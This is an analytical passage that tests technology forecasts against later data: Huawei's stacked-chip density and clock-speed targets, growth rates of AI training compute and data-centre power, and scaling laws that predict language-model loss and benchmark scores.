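KOCPC's *Huawei’s latest 2026 Kirin paper claims a process node of only 1.5μm* (2026) lists Huawei's planned density for every year, though the 1.5μm in its headline is the bonding pitch, not a process node. The planned density rises slowly from 238 to 292 in 2030, then jumps past 400 in 2031. About 60% of the growth, measured in doublings, comes in that final year. Gizmochina's *Huawei previews Kirin 2026 chip with higher transistor density and efficiency* (2026) reports that Huawei calls the last step a "revolutionary doubling upgrade", but an increase from 292 to 400 is only 37%.

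The STEEL Team and colleagues think the jump implies a third layer, some use of EUV machines, or a much denser process on each layer. Their measurements allow a rough check. Two full layers of N+3 would have a density of 308 by Huawei's formula, and the Kirin 9050 Pro's 238 is 77% of that. The table applies the same 77% to other combinations. N+4 and N+5 are possible future processes that SMIC hasn't announced, and the STEEL Team and colleagues estimated their dimensions.

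| Process | Density of one layer | Two layers at 77% | Three layers at 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| N+3 | 154 | 238 | 357 |
| N+4 (estimated) | 187 | 289 | 434 |
| N+5 (estimated) | 222 | 343 | 515 |

Two layers of N+4 come very close to Huawei's 292 for 2030, and a third layer would take density past 400. The target therefore looks physically reachable without EUV, provided SMIC manages one more process step and Huawei can manufacture and cool three layers. If the lower die is N+2, the current chip achieves 85% of its full density instead of 77%, and three layers of N+3 would reach 392, just short of the target.

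Stacking also gives smaller gains with each added layer, although each layer uses about as much silicon as the last. The second layer can add at most one doubling, the third 0.58 of a doubling and the fourth 0.42.

Manufacturing yield is the main risk. TechSoda reports that Huawei favours bonding whole wafers, partly because export controls restrict the equipment for placing individual dies. With whole wafers, the manufacturer can't discard bad dies before joining them. If 80% of the dies on each wafer worked, 64% of two-layer stacks and 51% of three-layer stacks would work, before any repairs. He Tingbo reports a yield of nearly 100% with spare connections, but this seems to refer to the bonding, not the finished processor. Huawei uses the chip only in its most expensive phones, and *Huawei нашла новый способ сделать SoC Kirin плотнее, не уменьшая транзисторы* (2026) describes this as a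 possible sign of production difficulties.

### How much one chip can prove

Only one LogicFolding chip is on sale, so the law has one data point. Including the earlier flat chips gives a density series of 126, 126, 155 and 238 for 2023 to 2026. Farmer and Lafond's method, without autocorrelation, then forecasts 687 for 2031, with a 95% range from 24 to about 20,000. That range is too wide to be useful for planning. The central forecast isn't useful either, because it treats the one-time gain from adding a second layer as a recurring one.

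A more informative baseline uses the flat chips alone. Their density grew by about 11% a year from 2023 to 2025. Continuing at that rate from 238 in 2026 gives 400 in 2031, which is Huawei's target. Adding the second layer in 2026 raised density well above the old trend, but reaching the target from there requires growth no faster than the old rate. Sustaining that rate won't be easy, since the old growth came from a single process step and SMIC's next one will be harder. But because the old rate is enough to reach the target, success in 2031 wouldn't distinguish a new law from the old trend.

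Clock speed separates the two much better. It grew by only 2.8% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate the 2026 chip's 3.1 GHz would become 3.4 GHz in 2029 and 3.6 GHz in 2031, while Huawei plans 4 GHz and 5 GHz. Clock speed is also closer to what the law is about. Intel's 30 GHz forecast is a reason for caution, because heat stopped the trend behind it. He Tingbo concedes that τ "is a time law, not a joule law", so a chip that ran ten times faster on ten times the power would satisfy the law.

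### Is it new?

Tom's Hardware reports that Ian Cutress, chief analyst at More Than Moore, called the law "a repackaging of what the industry has always done". *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* (Hutcheson, 2026) also finds little new in it. Caixin Global's *Huawei’s Chip Design Vision Faces Reality Check* (2026) reports that NVIDIA and TSMC said chip makers had been stacking dies for a decade. It adds that poor yields helped end Intel's Lakefield, an earlier stacked processor.

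The critics are right that a law about reducing delay predicts very little, since engineers have always tried to reduce it. Their criticism of the engineering is less convincing. TSMC's roadmap had a bonding pitch of 6 μm for 2025, and Intel's and AMD's stacked processors use 9 μm. Huawei's paper reports 1.5 μm, which would fit 16 times as many connections into each square millimetre as TSMC's pitch and 36 times as many as Intel's or AMD's. If teardowns confirm that figure, Huawei is ahead in this one respect.

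Bernstein's analysts called the chip an underestimated breakthrough but warned that yield and heat remain problems for mass production. Bloomberg also reported that Qualcomm, the American phone-chip company, had agreed to license Huawei patents, including some behind LogicFolding. Neither company's announcement mentioned LogicFolding, and the deal covers many other technologies, so it is weak evidence that a competitor finds the method valuable.

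### The completed form

The table puts Huawei's claim into the form used for Halden, with wording that would let an outsider judge it.

| Entry | Huawei's claim | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | Density equivalent to 1.4 nm | MTr/mm² by Huawei's formula, per footprint and per area of silicon, with the number of layers |
| Starting value | 238 in 2026 | 238 per footprint and 119 per area of silicon, after a laboratory has measured the cells on both dies |
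| Rate | α of about 1.3 a year for phones, with τ undefined | The yearly clock speeds below, which a phone on sale must sustain for ten minutes |
| Target | More than 400 by 2031, or between 2026 and 2035 | At least 400 per footprint by 31 December 2031, in a chip with a million sold |
| Settling source | Huawei's papers | A named teardown laboratory, with a second as backup |
| Failure of the target | None given | Less than 400 on the closing date |
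| Failure of the law | None given | A clock speed below 3.7 GHz at the end of 2029 |

The 3.7 GHz limit is midway between Huawei's plan and the old trend on a logarithmic scale. The clock speed has to be one the phone can sustain, because the STEEL Team and colleagues found that some cores in the 2025 chip couldn't hold their rated maximum.

The milestones combine the schedules from KOCPC and Huawei's paper with the rates of 2023 to 2025. The three-layer test chip is a suggested addition, because a product planned for 2031 should have a working prototype about two years earlier.

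| End of | Density: plan | Density: old rate | Clock: plan | Clock: old rate | Also watch for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 252 | 264 | 3.39 GHz | 3.19 GHz | Bonding pitch of 1 μm |
| 2028 | 266 | 293 | 3.71 GHz | 3.28 GHz | Folded chips in cheaper phones, a sign of better yield |
| 2029 | 277 | 325 | 4.0 GHz | 3.37 GHz | Bonding pitch of 0.72 μm; a working three-layer test chip |
| 2030 | 292 | 360 | 4.3 GHz | 3.47 GHz | An Ascend 990 with logic on both layers |
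| 2031 | 400+ | 400 | 5.0 GHz | 3.57 GHz | A third layer or a denser process in a phone on sale |

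## Forecasts of AI training compute and data-centre size

Huawei's law has only one data point, but researchers have published growth rates for AI computing since 2018, so we can already score several of them. The best-known early rate, a doubling of training compute every 3.4 months, gives a forecast for 2025 about 50,000 times too high. A 2025 forecast for the power of the largest AI sites has so far been slightly too low. A third forecast, that companies will be able to train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, still looks possible but depends heavily on how much they are willing to spend.

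### The 3.4-month doubling

The 3.4-month figure comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute". It estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017. Over that period the compute in the largest training runs had grown about 300,000-fold. Extending the trend to July 2025 works as follows:

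1. AlexNet used about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations (FLOP).
2. Multiplying by 300,000 gives 1,740 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero, or 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.
3. From October 2017 to July 2025 is 93 months, which is 27.4 doublings at the 3.4-month rate.
4. The forecast is therefore 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the error is −15.6 doublings. OpenAI's estimates could be off by a factor of two or three, but this would change the error by less than two doublings.

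OpenAI didn't forecast that far ahead. It thought the trend could continue for "several more years" and warned that past trends couldn't show how long it would last. But the trend failed over a shorter period too. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, argued that growth had stalled. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, while a 3.4-month doubling time implied about 550 times as much, an error of −8.5 doublings in less than three years.

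The trend broke because it depended on rapidly growing budgets. OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. In 2018 the largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars. If a dollar bought 41% more computing each year, spending on the largest run had to grow about eightfold a year to stay on the trend. Starting from $5 million, it would have reached $1 trillion, about what the world spent on hardware of all kinds in 2018, in just under six years. Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) pointed out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth would quickly make experiments unaffordable.

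OpenAI's original post gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with an 18-month version of Moore's Law, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). OpenAI later changed these figures to 3.4 months and two years. The change from 3.5 to 3.4 months alone raises the forecast for 2025 by 70%.

### Slower rates and a new acceleration

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original analysis. Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. A separate group of very large models appeared in late 2015. Their training compute started about 100 times higher than that of other models and doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months.

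This helps to explain OpenAI's faster rate, because a single line drawn from ordinary systems to exceptionally large ones is steeper than the trend within either group. The division is partly a matter of judgement, since Sevilla and colleagues picked the large models by intuition and then found a statistical threshold that justified the choice.

The slower rate for large models was then wrong in the opposite direction. The table compares its forecasts for July 2025 with those from OpenAI's rate and from the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI used in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). The actual value that month was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

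| Growth rate | Starting point | Forecast (FLOP) | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months (OpenAI) | 1.5 × 10²³ in October 2017 | 2.6 × 10³¹ | −15.6 |
| Doubling every 9.9 months (Sevilla and colleagues, large models) | 8 × 10²³ in early 2022 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | +5.1 |
| Doubling every 5.7 months (Sevilla and colleagues, other models) | 8 × 10²³ in early 2022 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | +2.1 |
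| Fourfold a year (Epoch AI) | 5 × 10²⁵ in August 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | +1.5 |

Part of the +5.1 comes from comparing a record-setting model with a trend line fitted to many large models. But growth also sped up, because investment surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Changes in spending therefore explain both the slowdown and the recovery. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six.

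### The power of the largest sites

Companies train large models in data centres that hold many thousands of AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 such systems, each on a single campus. The electrical power of the leading systems had doubled every year since 2019 (90% range 1.6- to 2.2-fold). The largest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, at about 300 megawatts (MW).

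Eighteen months of yearly doubling from 300 MW gives 300 × 2^1.5, or about 850 MW, for September 2026. That month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the largest operating site, Colossus 2, at about 946 MW, only 0.2 doublings above the projection.

This is one site, and both power figures are estimates. They may also measure different things. Pilz and colleagues counted the peak power of the whole site, including cooling. The 946 MW probably covers only the computing equipment, since Epoch used that measure in a related analysis published the same day. Adding 20% for cooling and other overheads would raise it to about 1,140 MW and give an error of +0.4.

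Pilz and colleagues also extrapolated other measures to June 2026. The table compares these projections with estimates for the leading sites in spring 2026, taken from Epoch AI, including its list of record-setting data centres. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one NVIDIA H100, the standard AI chip of 2023. New Carlisle, in Indiana, is an Amazon site that the AI company Anthropic uses.

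| Quantity | Extrapolated | Estimated | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 760,000 (Meta Prometheus) | +0.6 |
| Power | 600 MW | 1,100 MW (New Carlisle) | +0.9 |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | about $24 billion (New Carlisle) | +0.8 |

The last figure is Epoch's total of $35 billion minus $11 billion for the building, at Pilz and colleagues' estimate of $10 billion per gigawatt (GW). The two groups may also convert chips to H100-equivalents differently. But all three errors are positive, so growth has probably been faster than the forecast.

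Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for equipment power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Eighteen months of data can't reliably distinguish that from a doubling every twelve months, but starting from 300 MW, the two rates give about 24 GW and 11 GW for June 2030. Pilz and colleagues' figure is 9 GW, which they think would be very hard to supply at one location, so they expect companies to spread training over several sites. If that happens, the size of the largest site will no longer show how much computing a company can use for one model.

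### How Epoch AI reached 2 × 10²⁹

In 2024 the largest training runs used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fourfold annual growth for six years multiplies this by 4,096, giving about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. Epoch AI examined whether power, chips, data and communication delays would allow a run of that size.

For power, it started from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP:

1. Meta used 16,000 H100 chips. At 1.7 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they needed 27 MW.
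2. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large.
3. Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient. Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would save another factor of two, and training for longer would spread the work over three times as many days. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24.
4. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or roughly 6 GW.

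Epoch estimated the power supply by assuming that US data-centre capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest company might control a third of that and devote 80% of its share to one run. The run would then have about 8 GW, slightly more than it would need.

The estimate for data uses two rules of thumb. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model and tokens are the small pieces of text it learns from. An efficient run uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Combining the two gives

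compute ≈ 0.3 × tokens²

so 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP requires about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch estimated that the public web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text, and that images and video could add the equivalent of another 400 trillion.

Delays matter because a model learns from batches of data one after another, and each batch has to pass through its layers in order. Companies can process more data at once by making the batches larger, but beyond a certain size this helps very little. Epoch's ranges for all the constraints were:

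| Constraint | Assumed supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays | runs of up to nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power as the tightest constraint and chips the next. It left open whether companies would pay for such a run, so the estimate could still be right even if nobody attempts one by then.

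### Checking the assumptions in 2026

The assumption about chips has held up well. Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips produced to grow by 30–100% a year and performance per chip to grow by 44%, which implies that the computing power produced each year grows 1.9- to 2.9-fold. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than the sixfold growth of 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they aren't statistically significant.

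Customers had received about 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 20 million H100-equivalents for nearly five months, if they used 8-bit numbers and ran at 40% of their maximum speed. Epoch reasoned that one company could get that many only if the world had about 100 million. If the world total doubles every nine months, it will pass 100 million around the end of 2027.

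Power for AI also seems to have grown at least as fast as Epoch assumed, but the estimates are inconsistent. The 2024 analysis implied about 6.5 GW for AI in North America at the end of 2025. Tech Jack Solutions, a secondary source, gives about 30 GW worldwide for that date, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares the total to New York State's peak demand. If half of it was in the United States, US capacity was about 15 GW, or 1.2 doublings above the 2024 figure. But an earlier Epoch AI estimate put US capacity at only 5 GW.

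The weakest assumption is that one training run could use 26% of all AI capacity. AI companies currently divide their power about equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, or about 8% each on average. A third of that is less than 3%. At 3% instead of 26%, the largest run would be about a ninth as large. But this calculation leaves out Google, which has more chips of its own, and companies could choose to concentrate their hardware on one model.

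The same problem makes a data centre's size a poor guide to the size of a training run. Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. That much hardware could perform about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, 14 times as much as Grok 4's training run. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned systems had consistently been about ten times as powerful as the largest training runs required.

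### How long can spending keep growing?

In 2024 Epoch cited reported plans for a $100 billion data centre as evidence that companies might pay for such large runs. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta later planned combined capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

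But in June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth would then require outside money or cuts elsewhere. Epoch's August case study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. By the third quarter Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on computing, and that spending was quadrupling each year. Two more years at that rate would take it to about $640 billion, nearly as much as the four larger companies together planned to spend in 2026.

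Investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026. If it grew by 77% a year and GDP by 5%, it would reach about 11% of GDP by early 2030. That is physically possible, but investors would have to expect enormous revenue from AI.

Training compute has also grown because runs have become longer, by about 1.4-fold a year according to Pilz and colleagues. At that rate, the largest run would take 16 months in 2030. Companies are unlikely to train for that long, because a run started later could use better chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, growth in compute would fall from fourfold to about threefold a year. At threefold a year from 2024, compute would reach 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030, 2.5 doublings below Epoch's figure.

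Forecasters disagree about whether growth will slow before 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects growth to continue until then, but lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy as possible causes of a slowdown. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on an online forum, expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. A six-month doubling time would then lengthen to 18–24 months, close to that of Moore's Law. If the slowdown began in mid-2028, the largest training run in mid-2030 would use about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

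### Computing power per dollar

Computing power per dollar has improved much more steadily than training compute has grown. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimated that it doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, or grew 32% a year. Epoch assumed a doubling every two years in its 2024 analysis, or 41% a year. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Epoch's current figure for AI chips is 37% a year, a doubling every 2.2 years.

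If the 37% rate had applied throughout 2021–2026, a five-year forecast at the older rate would have an error of only +0.3 doublings. The periods behind the two rates may overlap, so this isn't a clean backtest.

The costs of whole sites are less encouraging. Colossus cost about $35,000 per H100-equivalent in March 2025, and the estimates for New Carlisle a year later give about $34,000. A 37% improvement would have lowered the cost to $26,000. But Pilz and colleagues say that one in ten of their cost estimates may be wrong by more than a factor of three, so this comparison can't show that progress stopped.

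Fourfold annual growth in training compute is two doublings a year, and cheaper computing provides less than half of one doubling. Companies have to get the rest mainly by spending more. Forecasting training compute therefore largely means forecasting budgets, which can change much faster than chip prices.

### Why the record is hard to score

Anyone scoring these forecasts needs to know how much compute the largest models used, but leading companies no longer publish it for their closed models. Fourfold annual growth from August 2024 implies a record of about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP by September 2026. The largest known run is still Grok 4's, about 0.8 doublings lower. Growth may have slowed, or a company may have trained a larger model without disclosing its compute.

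A newer model doesn't always use more compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released several months earlier. A forecaster who tracked OpenAI's latest model would have recorded a decline, while one who tracked the largest model so far would have recorded no change.

Companies have also shifted computing towards reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The model may have to generate huge numbers of attempts, and forecasters must decide whether to count those as training. This choice already affected growth estimates in 2018. Epoch AI reports that AlphaGo Zero's practice games took about 100 times as much compute as training the network on them. OpenAI's estimate appears to include the games. Excluding them would reduce growth from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero to about 3,000-fold,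 or one doubling every 5.4 months, which is close to Sevilla and colleagues' rate for ordinary models.

Some models also use more compute to answer a question, which adds to inference compute rather than training compute. A company can therefore improve its products and buy many more chips without setting a new record for training compute. The next section covers how much performance the company gains from each use of compute.

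A testable forecast would count all the compute used to produce the final model, including compute for reinforcement learning and for generating any training data. The table gives milestones for three growth rates, starting from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2024.

| Middle of | Threefold a year | Fourfold a year | Fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 8.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 3.1 × 10²⁸ |
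| 2030 | 3.6 × 10²⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 7.8 × 10²⁹ |

If outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, they can't reliably distinguish threefold from fourfold growth until about 2028. Epoch can detect a slowdown earlier by following data-centre construction in satellite images and permits. The largest site on its list is Meta's Hyperion, planned to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. If Hyperion and similar sites are late, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 becomes less likely, whatever companies disclose about their models.

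## Predicting model performance from training compute

Predicting performance from a forecast of training compute requires a known relation between the two. This relation is reliable enough for training loss that runs using at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute could predict its final loss. Benchmark scores are much harder to predict. In one collection of 46 tasks, only 18 improved regularly as loss fell. None of these relations describes how performance changes over time. The 2024 "densing law" does give a monthly rate, but its predictions failed when tested on how well later models recall facts.

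### Loss, model size and data

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical p of e⁻², or about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. This is the same kind of curve as Wright's law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a form with a floor:

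L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of training.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict text.
- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited training.
- A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from many small training runs.

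Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658. For Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the prediction works as follows:

1. The size term is 482.01 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 = 0.0815.
2. The data term is 2,085.43 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 = 0.0752.
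3. The predicted loss is 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974.

The same equation gives 2.000 for Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Gopher's size term is smaller, at 0.050, but its data term is larger, at 0.132.

The difference looks tiny because E makes up 92% of Chinchilla's loss, and no amount of training can reduce E. The part above the floor, L − E, is the reducible loss. If a developer always splits compute C between size and data in the best way, the reducible loss falls as C^(−γ), where

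γ = αβ / (α + β) = 0.178

Doubling the compute cuts the reducible loss by 12%, and halving that loss takes about 49 times as much compute. By this relation, a well-balanced run could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

### Why two studies gave different advice

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing both equally, by a factor of about 3.2. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the recommended model sizes differ by a factor of five. Many developers followed the earlier advice and trained very large models on about 300 billion tokens each.

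Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of them. This was an out-of-sample test, since the advice came before the result, but it compared only two large models.

Both studies had measured smooth power laws, so a good fit couldn't show which was right. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result and then changed one part of the procedure at a time. The best model size grows as C^a, where C is training compute, and the table gives their estimates of a on one of their two data sets. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.88, or 0.73 after an adjustment, and Hoffmann and colleagues had found about 0.5.

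| Procedure | Estimate of a | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.997 |

Leaving out the last layer underestimates compute by about 10% for larger models but by about 90% for the smallest ones, which changes the slope of the fitted line. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens, a period at the start of training when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) rises gradually. Small models couldn't learn efficiently until it ended, so they seemed to need more data than they did. The batches of text were also too large for them, which left only a few hundred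 adjustments.

Hoffmann and colleagues gave the right advice, but their explanation of Kaplan and colleagues' error was mostly wrong. They blamed the way Kaplan and colleagues reduced the learning rate during training, but the fourth row shows that this had little effect.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also trace the gap to small models and uncounted parameters. They add that Kaplan and colleagues' relation between compute and loss has no term for irreducible loss, which helps explain why its exponent is only 0.057 instead of 0.178. The first exponent describes total loss and the second describes reducible loss, so they can't be compared directly.

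More recent evidence suggests that tuning matters most. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. No law was visible with 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size. A rough one appeared with 64, and it became accurate only with 256. The way they counted parameters made little difference to how well the laws fit. Small models are the most sensitive to their settings, so a small experiment with little tuning can produce a misleading slope at the sizes where the extrapolation starts.

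### Errors in the Chinchilla equation

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their advice in three ways, and the equation above was the third. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the more than 400 training runs from the colours and positions of points on a published chart. The published equation didn't fit them, for two reasons:

- Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Token counts are so large that this alone inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run.
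- The program that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. One of the lead authors later confirmed this.

The early stop also made the error range implausibly narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for a. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take more than 600,000 training runs, and their own interval is about 50 times as wide.

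The corrected constants support the original advice. They imply about 20 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues actually used, whereas the published constants implied about 70. But the uncertainty grows with scale, and for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more the data are consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

This uncertainty remains even after a careful search for the best constants. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other constants that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as those found by the standard method. They extrapolated each resulting equation to 300 times the compute of the largest run. Depending on the data set, the most pessimistic equation predicted that reaching the same loss would take 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic one predicted.

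Some of that spread comes from poor optimization, since the standard method's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But on artificial data, two equations within 1% of the best possible fit still gave results that differed by a factor of 75. These factors compare extreme cases, so they aren't 95% ranges, but they show that a single fitted curve can hide most of the uncertainty.

The form of the equation is uncertain too. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla form with a newer one on the same runs. The two forms had almost the same error at the most distant scale when they were fitted to a full grid of model sizes and token counts. When they were fitted to only part of the grid, the newer form's error was about one-sixth of the Chinchilla form's. Choosing the right form therefore matters much more when a developer has only a sparse set of runs.

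### GPT-4's loss, predicted in advance

The most convincing success is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 with up to 10,000 times less compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this curve to predict the model's final loss on its own computer code, which wasn't in the training data. The prediction used no results from the GPT-4 run and was very close to the actual loss.

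This out-of-sample success covers only one run, and OpenAI both made the forecast and reported the result. It shows the match on a chart but does not state the error as a number.

A small error in predicted loss can also correspond to a large error in compute. With Chinchilla's values, a 10% error in the reducible loss changes the total loss by only 0.8%, which would be hard to see on a chart. But if the reducible loss is 10% higher than forecast, reaching the forecast takes 1.7 times as much compute, or nearly five months of growth at fourfold a year. Forecasters should therefore report the error in compute as well as in loss.

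OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

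Excluding the hardest problems was reasonable, because nobody can measure a trend in a success rate that is almost zero. But those problems matter most to someone worried about new abilities. OpenAI also reports a trend that reversed. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of its outcome, but GPT-4 did very well.

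### From loss to benchmark scores

A downstream scaling law relates a model's loss to its performance on a particular task. In the best case, the score y is a simple function of the loss x, such as y = a × e^(cx) + b. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, followed such a curve closely. On the others, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed only noise.

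The results also depended on details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text. On a test of conversational question answering, one collection seemed better when they measured loss on web text, and the other when they measured it on computer code. Results on another test, CommonsenseQA, followed a clean trend in one study but rose and then fell in another, which used fewer answer choices.

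Benchmark scores can change irregularly as training compute grows, even when the loss falls smoothly. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces this irregularity in multiple-choice tests to the probability that models assign to wrong answers. Suppose two models both assign the right answer a probability of 40%. One assigns 20% to each of three wrong answers and gets the question right. The other assigns 50% to a single wrong answer and gets the question wrong. Both models have the same loss on the right answer, so this loss alone can't predict the score.

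The figure of 39% may understate how many benchmarks are predictable in principle, because Lourie and colleagues used existing models, many of them small, and a small model may score no better than chance on a hard test. One task that seemed to have no trend showed one when the models covered a wider range of loss. Lourie and colleagues also say that better methods may overcome these difficulties.

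*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that a simple law can predict benchmark accuracy from training compute without predicting loss first. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because a developer who keeps the data and training method the same can get a regular curve, but a forecaster comparing models from different companies can't hold those constant.

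*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) deals with such mixed collections by estimating the best score models can attain at a given level of compute, instead of the average. This is often more useful for a dated target, which is usually about the best model. But the estimate depends on a few exceptional models, so an unusual result can change it a lot.

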